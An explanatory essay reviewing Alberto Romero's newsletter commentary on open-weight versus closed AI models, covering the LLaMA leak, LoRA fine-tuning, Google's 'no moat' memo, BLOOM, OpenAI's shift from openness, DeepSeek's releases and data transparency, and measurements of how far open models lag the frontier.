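# Alberto Romero on open and closed AI models and Google's "no moat" memo

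## The LLaMA leak and the "no moat" memo

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer who publishes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI for readers with no technical training. Data Stand-UP!, a podcast that interviewed him in August 2022, described his background as three years of machine-learning engineering and about a year and a half of writing. He wrote in the newsletter's launch post that his friends and family knew next to nothing about a technology that already ranked their search results and picked their music, and that he wanted to close that gap. According to Romero, the newsletter has no advertising or sponsors. Subscribers pay for it, and only they can read the full archive.

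Since 2022 the newsletter has followed the contest between AI models that anyone can download and models that companies keep on their own servers. Two events in the spring of 2023 did much to shape that argument. Someone leaked LLaMA, a Meta language model, online. A Google engineer then warned colleagues in a memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold its lead against the people now tinkering with LLaMA.

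The leak made public LLaMA's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, whether or not it also publishes the training data and code. A model is strictly open source only if the developer releases what people need to study, change and share it. Users of a closed model don't get the weights. They send text to the owner's app or programming interface and get text back. Romero and the Google memo both tend to use "open source" where "open-weight" would be the exact term. LLaMA in early 2023 was properly neither, because Meta gave the weights only to approved applicants, a practice called gating.

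### From gated release to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Under the terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, Meta would decide case by case, and nobody could use the model commercially.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-weight version ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and scored higher on most benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. They trained small models on far more text than was customary, which made training more expensive but saved money each time the model ran. LLaMA was still some way behind the best models. After a little extra training on instructions, the largest version scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, against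 77.4% for an OpenAI model of the time.

Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public before. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests to sites such as GitHub, but these did little to stop the torrents.

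Hobbyists began by making LLaMA smaller. Its weights normally take up 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits, called quantisation, cut the smallest model from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded what followed almost day by day. A Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, produced one token (a word or piece of a word) every ten seconds. A Pixel phone took 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and by the next day someone had an older Pixel down to one second per token. Willison had seen no robust comparison of how much the rounding reduced quality.

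Another drawback of the leaked model was that it only continued text. Someone who wanted a poem had to type the beginning of a page on which a poem would naturally come next. On 13 March, a Stanford team addressed this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with suitable answers. In a preliminary evaluation of single exchanges, they found the result similar to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and they estimated that reproducing their model would cost under $600.

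Willison broke that sum down into less than $100 for three hours on eight A100 GPUs and $500 for OpenAI, whose model had generated the 52,000 training examples using 175 handwritten ones as a pattern. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbade it for anyone building a competitor, which is one reason the Stanford team barred commercial use of Alpaca. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours. Touvron and colleagues had used 82,432 hours on the same type of GPU to train the original 7-billion-parameter model, more than 3,400 times as much. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for nearly all of the training and a closed model had generated the examples.

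Vicuna followed on 30 March, built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports a training cost of around $300 and free training data, taken from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on ShareGPT. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

### Why adapting the model was cheap

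A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving W unchanged and training a small correction to add to it, a method they named low-rank adaptation. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes Wx + BAx. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The experimenter chooses a small value for r, the rank. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

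The smallest LLaMA has an internal width of 4,096, so a square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of the correction as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. At rank 8, the correction has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained values, or one for every 256 numbers in the original matrix.

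A correction this thin can shift the output along only eight of 4,096 directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that teaching a new task to a model that already handles language well takes a change of about that size. In their tests on four models, including GPT-3, LoRA did as well as or better than full fine-tuning.

LoRA mostly saves memory, and the ratio of 1 in 256 does not make training 256 times cheaper. The usual training algorithm stores two running averages for every number it adjusts, and it needs neither for a frozen matrix. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but speed rose by only about a quarter, because every example still has to pass through the whole of W. The need for so much memory had kept amateurs from training such models. Stanford had used eight data-centre GPUs for Alpaca, and within days a programmer named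 Eric Wang had a LoRA version that trained in hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. The corrections also make small files, which are easy to share separately from the model.

All of this requires access to the model's weights, W. A customer who can only send text to a closed model can't freeze or correct them, which is why the leak mattered much more than another good chatbot would have.

### The memo

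Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, drew a business conclusion from these few weeks in a memo. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named Sernau as the author and reported that the memo appeared inside Google in early April. The memo's timeline runs to 15 April, so he probably kept adding to it. An anonymous person later shared it on a public Discord server, and on 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on the site of SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #26*, covered it four days later under the heading "Open-source AI is on fire".

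In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers, a sense popularized by the investor Warren Buffett. Sernau thought Google's advantage in AI was its technology, and that this advantage was shrinking. He wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

Sernau's argument depends on how quickly people can improve a model. A LoRA correction cost about $100 and took less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea could make one and share it. The corrections can also be combined. One person teaches the model to follow instructions, another adds dialogue, and a third adds the use of tools. Each correction has a low rank, but their sum can have a higher one (two of rank 8 can make one of rank 16). A company that retrains a giant model from scratch discards these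 additions. Sernau argued that, given enough rounds, a small model that many people keep improving will overtake a large one, and that Google's focus on its largest models was holding the company back.

He granted that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality, but said the gap was closing fast and people would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were comparable. He added that secrecy would not help, because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

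He advised Google to work with the outside developers and learn from them, take small models seriously, and publish the weights of some of its own. His precedents were Chrome and Android, which Google gives away while benefiting from owning the platform others build on. He thought Meta had reached that position by accident, because the volunteers were all improving an architecture that Meta could use directly in its products. He also thought OpenAI was making Google's mistakes and that open models would overtake it too unless it changed course.

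Sernau's argument relies heavily on the $100 figure, which is only the price of the last step. Willison's figures for Alpaca imply a rate of at most about $4 per A100-hour. At that rate, the 135,168 GPU-hours used to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would cost as much as $560,000, not counting the experiments that preceded the final run. Sernau's comparison therefore shows the cost of building on a strong base model that someone else has paid for, but gives little indication of the cost of the base model itself. He partly addressed this by pointing to Cerebras, which at the end of March released models it had trained from scratch. He took this to end the community's dependence on LLaMA, but he claimed only that the models beat earlier copies of GPT-3.

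His evidence on quality was thin as well. In the memo's chart, whose figures Willison gave in *Leaked Google document* (2023), plain LLaMA reached 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's own chatbot Bard 93%. Those are the GPT-4 grades from the Vicuna announcement, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. He also dated Vicuna one week after Alpaca, though the two announcements were seventeen days apart. Human judgments are better evidence, and he cited a Berkeley test in which people preferred the open chatbot Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, but that count gives Koala every tie. His closest result was for Open Assistant, a volunteer project whose model won 48.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT and lost 51.7%.

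### The first replies

Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a disclaimer. They disagreed with the memo, as did the other researchers they had asked, and they saved their reasons for a separate subscriber piece.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, answered the memo in July. Roth reported for The Verge, in *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*, that Hassabis believed the memo was authentic but rejected its conclusions. Roth drew on Nilay Patel's interview with Hassabis, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, in which Hassabis said he had not read the memo in detail. He disagreed with it because Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs, and he would bet on them to produce the next ones. He also asked what bad actors might do with powerful systems once they could get access to them.

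This is an incomplete reply to Sernau, who argued that Google could not keep its inventions to itself for long because its researchers were leaving for rivals and institutions all over the world were building on one another's work. If a breakthrough gives Google years of exclusive use, Hassabis is right and the memo is wrong, but a few months would not protect the company. Hassabis did not say in the interview which he expected. Asked whether inventing the next breakthroughs was the moat, he answered that he did not really think in terms of moats.

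Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had gone into several open models, raised a more damaging objection. On 5 May it agreed that the technical moat was eroding, but thought that Google's business and resources were still a moat. The post's writer used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who searched with Bing instead of Google, even though Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Bing. The AI Breakdown's *What the Open Source AI Insurgency Means for Google and OpenAI* picked up a similar view from the discussion on Twitter, that OpenAI's moat was the developers already building on its models.

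Sernau partly accepted this, as his mention of Chrome and Android shows. But his prediction about paying customers assumes that people compare models on quality and restrictions, and choose the free one when it is about as good. Most people use a product that contains a model, and they stay with it out of habit or because their work is already there. A free model of equal quality would take few of these customers away, even if everything Sernau wrote about LoRA is true.

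## Who should control AI models?

Sernau warned Google that it could not keep its lead in AI to itself. Romero had already argued, in his summer 2022 essay *BLOOM Is the Most Important AI Model of the Decade*, that it was wrong for a few companies to try to keep AI to themselves. BLOOM is a language model that a large group of researchers had just finished training.

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collective of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers with support from over 250 institutions. They began work in January 2021 and trained the model for more than three months on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters (another name for weights), about as many as GPT-3, and a very similar design. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), describes training text from hundreds of sources in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face, the company that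 runs the main website for sharing models, announced the release on 12 July in *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), calling BLOOM the first multilingual model "trained in complete transparency".

BLOOM mattered to Romero for political reasons. All the other leading models belonged to a handful of rich for-profit labs, which had "absolute control over them", and he thought it morally wrong to monopolise a technology that could benefit so many people. He did not claim that BLOOM was technically new, and he granted that the big labs had models well ahead of GPT-3. Brooks (2025) later made a similar argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which people rely on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control.

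Meta and Google had already released the weights of some large models when Romero wrote, but he gave them little credit for it. He thought they would have released nothing without pressure from BigScience, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, another group that built open models, and that they kept their best work back because they made money from it.

Romero offered no evidence for the pressure, and the history partly contradicts him. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face's site was already distributing Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, before BigScience existed. His point about second-best models has held up much better. Scientific American reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for services they control.

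The essay's most ambitious claim is that a company forced by circumstances to open a model is doing something different from a group that believes in openness, even if the public gets a downloadable model either way. Romero thought BigScience stood for values that companies "can't represent by definition". But a company, Hugging Face, led the project, and Slator, a language-industry news site, also listed Nvidia and Microsoft among the contributors.

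### Independent scrutiny

A second argument for openness, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that researchers need access to a model's weights or code to truly study it. In March 2023, Anthropic opened its Claude model to customers and Google did the same with PaLM, in the same week that Stanford released Alpaca. In *What You May Have Missed #22*, Romero welcomed the two commercial releases because they gave developers an alternative to OpenAI. He still rated Alpaca the more important announcement, because researchers did not have that access to Claude or PaLM.

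The owner of a closed model may change it between experiments, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. A researcher who has a model's weights can keep a fixed copy, trace its calculations, and retrain it to see what changes. In his 2026 post *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

This is the stronger of Romero's two arguments, because it applies equally to a volunteer project and to a company that publishes for selfish reasons. But it covers only what researchers can learn from the weights. The weights don't come with a list of the training texts, so a researcher may be unable to tell whether a model solved an exam question or was trained on the answer.

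### OpenAI's promise

GPT-4 came out in the same week as Alpaca, and OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had built the model. Romero responded in *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*, which The Algorithmic Bridge published later in 2023. He opens with an invented announcement of a future GPT-7, in which OpenAI says it has built artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human or greater abilities. The fictional company won't explain how the system works or let anyone check the claim. It sells access to the technology while calling it possibly unsafe, and it supports regulating similar systems but not its own. Romero admits that the sarcasm may be excessive, but he calls the story "scarily close" to what happened with GPT-4.

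He contrasted this with OpenAI's first blog post, from 2015, when it was a non-profit. The founders promised to advance AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, one of those founders, had already complained about the change. Fortune (2023) quoted a February tweet in which he wrote that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source, as a counterweight to Google, and that Microsoft now effectively controlled it.

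OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report cites competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge on 15 March that the company had been "wrong" to favour open-source AI and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Asked why OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4, he put competition first, saying that the model had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing.

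OpenAI also had a case for becoming a business. In its 2018 charter, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (2023), it said that its main duty was to humanity and that it expected to need "substantial resources" to carry out its mission. In 2019 it set up an arm that could take investment, with investors' profits capped at 100 times what they put in. On this view, a company can serve everyone without giving its product away, by selling a good product and spending the money on research.

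Romero conceded much of this. He wrote that nobody would dispute a private company's right to choose profit, which he equated with survival, over sharing its work. He objected that OpenAI had won its early support by promising to be different and still talked as if it had "the moral high ground". Three weeks before GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the company's mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

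The charge of hypocrisy is strongest on money, since in the 2015 passage that Romero quotes, OpenAI promises freedom from financial obligations but doesn't mention releasing models. The charge doesn't settle who should control models, because OpenAI could have broken its word and still be right that publication is unwise. Sutskever's ranking weakens OpenAI's position more, because a company worried about competitors would hide its methods even if the model were harmless.

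His prediction has also fared badly. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on core reasoning tests, and that OpenAI trained both using techniques from its most advanced internal systems. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology to itself. This closely resembles the practice Romero had described in the BLOOM essay.

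### DeepSeek's methods and its data

By then Romero thought DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was keeping OpenAI's promise. It released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 with a detailed technical report. The next day, in *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025), Romero wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had given the public nothing like it. DeepSeek's researchers explained what had failed as well as what had worked. They reported, for example, that a small model improved more by training on R1's outputs than through the kind of trial-and-error training used for R1. Romero found it hilarious that a Chinese company was "doing the work OpenAI was named to do".

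A week later, in *7 Implications of DeepSeek's Victory Over American AI Companies* (2025), Romero discussed DeepSeek's "radical transparency" but noted that its models were only open-weight, because the company had not said where its training data came from, how good it was or how it had processed it. He called this missing information "arguably the most valuable insight they could provide".

Later audits suggest that he should have given the reservation more weight. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was 41. DeepSeek got 32, and Alibaba, which makes the open-weight Qwen models, got 26. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek directly behind OpenAI. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*,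 the company earned only two of the twelve points on data acquisition, both for explaining its use of text generated by other models. It earned none for naming its public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources, or for describing its annotators' pay and conditions.

The index is a harsh test of Romero's claim, because it also covers matters such as energy use and customer policies, and DeepSeek did not submit a report. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, looked only at data and came to a similar result. Its researchers rated R1 low on six of seven measures, though they noted DeepSeek's relatively detailed summaries of how it had prepared and refined the model. So Romero was right that DeepSeek disclosed far more than its American rivals about how to train a reasoning model, but it was about as secretive as they were about where the data came from.

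### Who gained control

Romero predicted in 2022 that BLOOM would help break big technology companies' "stranglehold" on language models. The best test of that prediction is a study by Longpre and colleagues of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, their main comparisons counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

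Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of open-model downloads, so the companies Romero was attacking also dominated the supply of open models, but their share then collapsed. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of each developer's share of downloads, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten developers with equal shares score 0.1. On this measure, concentration fell sharply up to 2024.

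The gains went mostly to individuals. The table compares who made the most downloaded models, by share of downloads.

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

BLOOM had little to do with this change, though the change seems to support Romero. Longpre and colleagues trace it to Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, and to the thousands of people who used LoRA to give it new artistic styles. BLOOM is not among their ten most downloaded models, either of all time or for the latest year. Downloads measure use, however, and a model that researchers built for other researchers could matter without many of them. Models that shared BLOOM's most distinctive quality, disclosed and available training data, also fell from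 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. That was the first year in which models without such data overtook those that met the strict definition of open source.

Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, this time among Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of the latest year's downloads. In July 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *Kimi K3* ranked the eight labs with the strongest models. All eight were companies, and the highest-ranked one with an open model was Moonshot, a Chinese start-up.

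In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that people wrongly apply ideas from free software to AI, and so overlook how few companies dominate large-scale AI development. A programmer with a laptop can write the next version of a free program, but almost nobody who downloads a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, could train its successor. Download counts also leave out everyone who uses a closed service. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

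Openness has therefore spread control over how people use and adapt models much further than control over which models get made. Lambert still counts the more limited spread of control over model-making as a gain. He thinks any single company would probably have trouble controlling such an important technology safely, and that strong open models reduce the labs' power. That is a good argument for having more competitors, including Chinese ones. But in 2022 Romero had hoped that people outside the big companies would build the leading models themselves.

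### Does motive matter?

Romero should have been wary of DeepSeek by the standard of his BLOOM essay. He did ask on 21 January 2025 whether it was sharing its models to collaborate, or to attract attention before closing them. Six days later he considered whether its openness was a tactic to upend the American market or a Chinese government plan to make the West dependent, and wrote that it was "hard to say". He concluded that a world-class open-weight model is good for everyone, wherever it comes from. But in the same passage he took the chief executive's stated aim of an open-source general intelligence as a sign that DeepSeek meant to benefit everyone. He had not given OpenAI's statements about humanity the same credit. DeepSeek had, however, released its best model, which OpenAI had not done.

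By July 2026, Romero's explanation had changed. In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, he attributed the openness of DeepSeek and Moonshot to a shortage of chips, which gives Chinese labs a strong incentive to share discoveries and build on one another's. "No one playing at that level is a saint", he wrote, after discussing Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had distilled its models. Lambert thinks the Chinese labs first released their models for similarly practical reasons: they needed users, attention and feedback.

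The two positions are compatible if a developer's motive affects whether it shares its next model but not whether people can use the current one. People who have downloaded a set of weights can keep using them whatever the developer's motive, but a company that publishes for advantage may stop when the advantage disappears. Mistral, a French start-up, launched in 2023 as an open-source lab but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year, according to Chatham House. Meta did more than any other company to popularise open weights, yet Lambert's 2026 ranking does not mark its leading model as open. DeepSeek has not followed them so far, and presented its V4 models as open source in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). If Romero is right about the chip shortage, though, Chinese labs will have less reason to share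 their models once they can get enough chips.

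## Do open models erase the closed labs' lead?

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's decisions about publishing matter to OpenAI only if their models can take its customers. Romero first argued in June 2022 that open models could do this. He wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that DALL·E 2, OpenAI's closed image model, had made 3 million images between 6 April and 18 May, while DALL·E mini, an open-source counterpart that ran on Hugging Face's site, was making 50 million a day. He concluded that OpenAI "can't compete against open-source".

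Romero's arithmetic is right. DALL·E 2 averaged about 71,000 images a day over six weeks, and DALL·E mini's 50 million a day was about 700 times as many. But the ratio mostly measures access. OpenAI was admitting 1,000 new users a week, while anyone with a browser could use DALL·E mini. The figures would look much the same if everybody preferred DALL·E 2 but couldn't get in, and Romero granted that its pictures were far better. The comparison does show that many people will use a worse model if they can't have the better one. A closed lab can fix that by letting more people in, without publishing anything.

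Romero's March 2023 issue of The Algorithmic Bridge that covered GPT-4 had the heading "Open-source AI is dying". Seven weeks later, another of his headings described open-source AI as "on fire". This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because in the March issue he also announced that the era of running GPT-3.5-level models on one's own machine had arrived.

Romero was cautious about the "no moat" memo. He summarised it and observed that people's reactions seemed to depend on whether they worked for a company or had a stake in open source, then wrote, "We can only wait to see how it all turns out". His caution was reasonable ten weeks after the LLaMA leak, though he had been much more confident a year earlier, when the evidence was much weaker.

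### What the cheap copies had learned

Later that month, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the belief that cheap copies would soon leave the top companies with no advantage. They cited the published memo as an example of this belief. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT, most of them from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data.

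About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on MMLU, a coding test and a set of factual questions, which all have right and wrong answers, the copies did no better than the plain models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help.

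The copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When Gudibande and colleagues asked their best copy how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which casts doubt on the Vicuna score in Sernau's memo.

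Copies did improve steadily as their base models got larger. Imitating a single skill also worked, and 6,000 examples in the style of the factual test brought a copy close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should focus on building better base models, a cost that Sernau's $100 figure didn't include.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta paid for the next base model, Llama 2, which came out in July 2023 with up to 70 billion weights. *What You May Have Missed #37* (Romero, 2023) covered the release mostly through quotations. Nathan Lambert thought the chat versions were on the same level as ChatGPT and called the release "a huge blow to the closed-source providers". The researcher Abeba Birhane said it abused the term "open source". Romero supported the complaint by citing a licence clause that forbade using Llama 2 or its outputs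 to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family. Under that licence, developers could continue the chain of shared improvements described in Sernau's memo only on Meta's own model.

In *Weekly Top Picks #41*, from August 2023, Romero (2023) described Meta's programming model Code Llama as "State-of-the-art (except GPT-4)". He also repeated what he said was a rumour that Meta could already train a Llama 3 at about GPT-4's level and would open-source everything. That December, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Weekly Top Picks #55* called an open-weight model from Mistral "very good". In *Weekly Top Picks #105*, from April 2025, Romero (2025) called the launch of Llama 4 "a PR disaster", citing the rush, a version that Meta had not released and unconfirmed rumours of contaminated test data, though he added that "not all is bad".

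### DeepSeek R1

By then the Chinese lab DeepSeek had given him a much stronger case. In December 2024 Romero had written that DeepSeek was surely not at the level of OpenAI or Google, "at least not yet". When it released R1 on 20 January 2025, he told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that either he had been "delusional" or he had been right at the time and DeepSeek had moved very quickly.

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model, on six main benchmarks. The largest difference was on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. Romero called the two models "basically the same model" by these measures. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, so he put the open-source community one month behind the leading closed lab.

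R1 came out 46 days after the full release of o1, but four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. By then OpenAI had also announced o3, which Romero described as much better than o1. R1 had matched the model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already built a better one.

Romero wrote that DeepSeek had built R1 at 5–10% of the cost of o1, but he took the figure from what the two companies charged developers. Those prices reflect any profit or loss the companies made, so they are a poor measure of what the models cost to train. Romero did ask whether DeepSeek was running at a loss. Customers care about the price, though, and a saving of 90% or more on a nearly equal model was the kind of competition Sernau had predicted.

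R1 also seemed to revive the case for cheaply copying a stronger model by training on its outputs. Romero was delighted that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, trained on R1's outputs, had matched OpenAI's o1-mini. This contradicts Gudibande and colleagues less than it appears to, because the Qwen models were far stronger than the LLaMA of early 2023 and the tests covered the kind of reasoning that R1's outputs taught. DeepSeek's researchers, whom Romero quotes, similarly concluded that the method has limits and that going further may still take more powerful base models and more trial-and-error training.

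A week later, with Nvidia's shares falling and DeepSeek's app at the top of the App Store, Romero published an essay with "DeepSeek's Victory" in its title. In it he denied that DeepSeek was the best AI company or built the best models. He thought some people wanted to believe it out of hostility to big technology companies, the US or AI in general. He also rejected the popular conclusion that labs no longer needed huge computing clusters. DeepSeek had perhaps 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, while Meta was heading for 1.3 million, and DeepSeek's chief executive had said that his problem was chips, not money. Efficiency had let DeepSeek get more out of its chips, but Romero still expected bigger models to be better.

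### Commoditising a rival's product

In the same essay, Romero explained how a free model could hurt OpenAI even if it never became the best. The mechanism is commoditisation, which means making a rival's paid product cheap or free so that the profit moves to another part of the business. Suppose one company sells AI models and another runs a social network that uses them. If the second company releases its own model for free, the first has to cut its prices to compete. Cheaper models lead more people to use AI, which raises demand for the products that go with it, and the second company profits from those. In Romero's version, the company selling models eventually gives up, and the company that gave its model away is left with a monopoly.

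The plan works only for a company with another business that gains from cheap models. Meta can put AI into its social platforms, where, in Romero's words, it already has "a near-monopoly". He could find nothing similar at DeepSeek, which was funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. The fund's profits didn't depend on the price of AI models, and Liang reminded Romero of a rich man with an expensive hobby. DeepSeek was still commoditising OpenAI's product, "whether by design or as a side effect", because its motive doesn't change the effect on OpenAI's prices.

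Meta's later conduct doesn't fit the theory well. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that Meta's business did not depend on locking up its models. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) contrasts that essay with the April 2026 launch of Muse Spark, a Meta model with no downloadable weights and an invitation-only API. A company that profits from cheap models everywhere should have released Muse Spark's weights too.

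Meta then returned to open models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Zuckerberg's stated reasons were that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the US needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, gave a simpler reason: Meta needed to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nolan also noted that Llama had brought Meta influence while rivals selling access to closed models took more of the revenue. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about openness but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone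 used Meta's systems.

The simplest explanation for these reversals is that a company that is behind has little to lose by giving away a model that few people would pay extra for. If so, companies in third place or lower will keep releasing open models, and the leaders will mostly keep their best models to themselves.

### How long is the lag?

In a July 2026 essay on Moonshot's Kimi K3, Romero wrote that experts used to put China six to nine months behind, and that the gap was now "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days". Later in the essay he qualified this, writing that K3 was a frontier model but that Anthropic and OpenAI "remain slightly ahead".

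The second statement is the accurate one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger model, on only 12.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as D − T, where D is its release date and T is the release date of the first closed model to score as high. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard tests, matching a GPT-5.4 released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag therefore does not measure how far the best closed model had advanced since that GPT-5.4. It also describes release day, when an open model is most competitive.

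The research group Epoch AI has repeatedly measured how far open models lag behind closed ones and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek estimated the lag for its own V4-Pro, according to Creative Collaboration's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and computer security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

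| Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | General (V4-Pro only) | 3–6 months | Creative Collaboration |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

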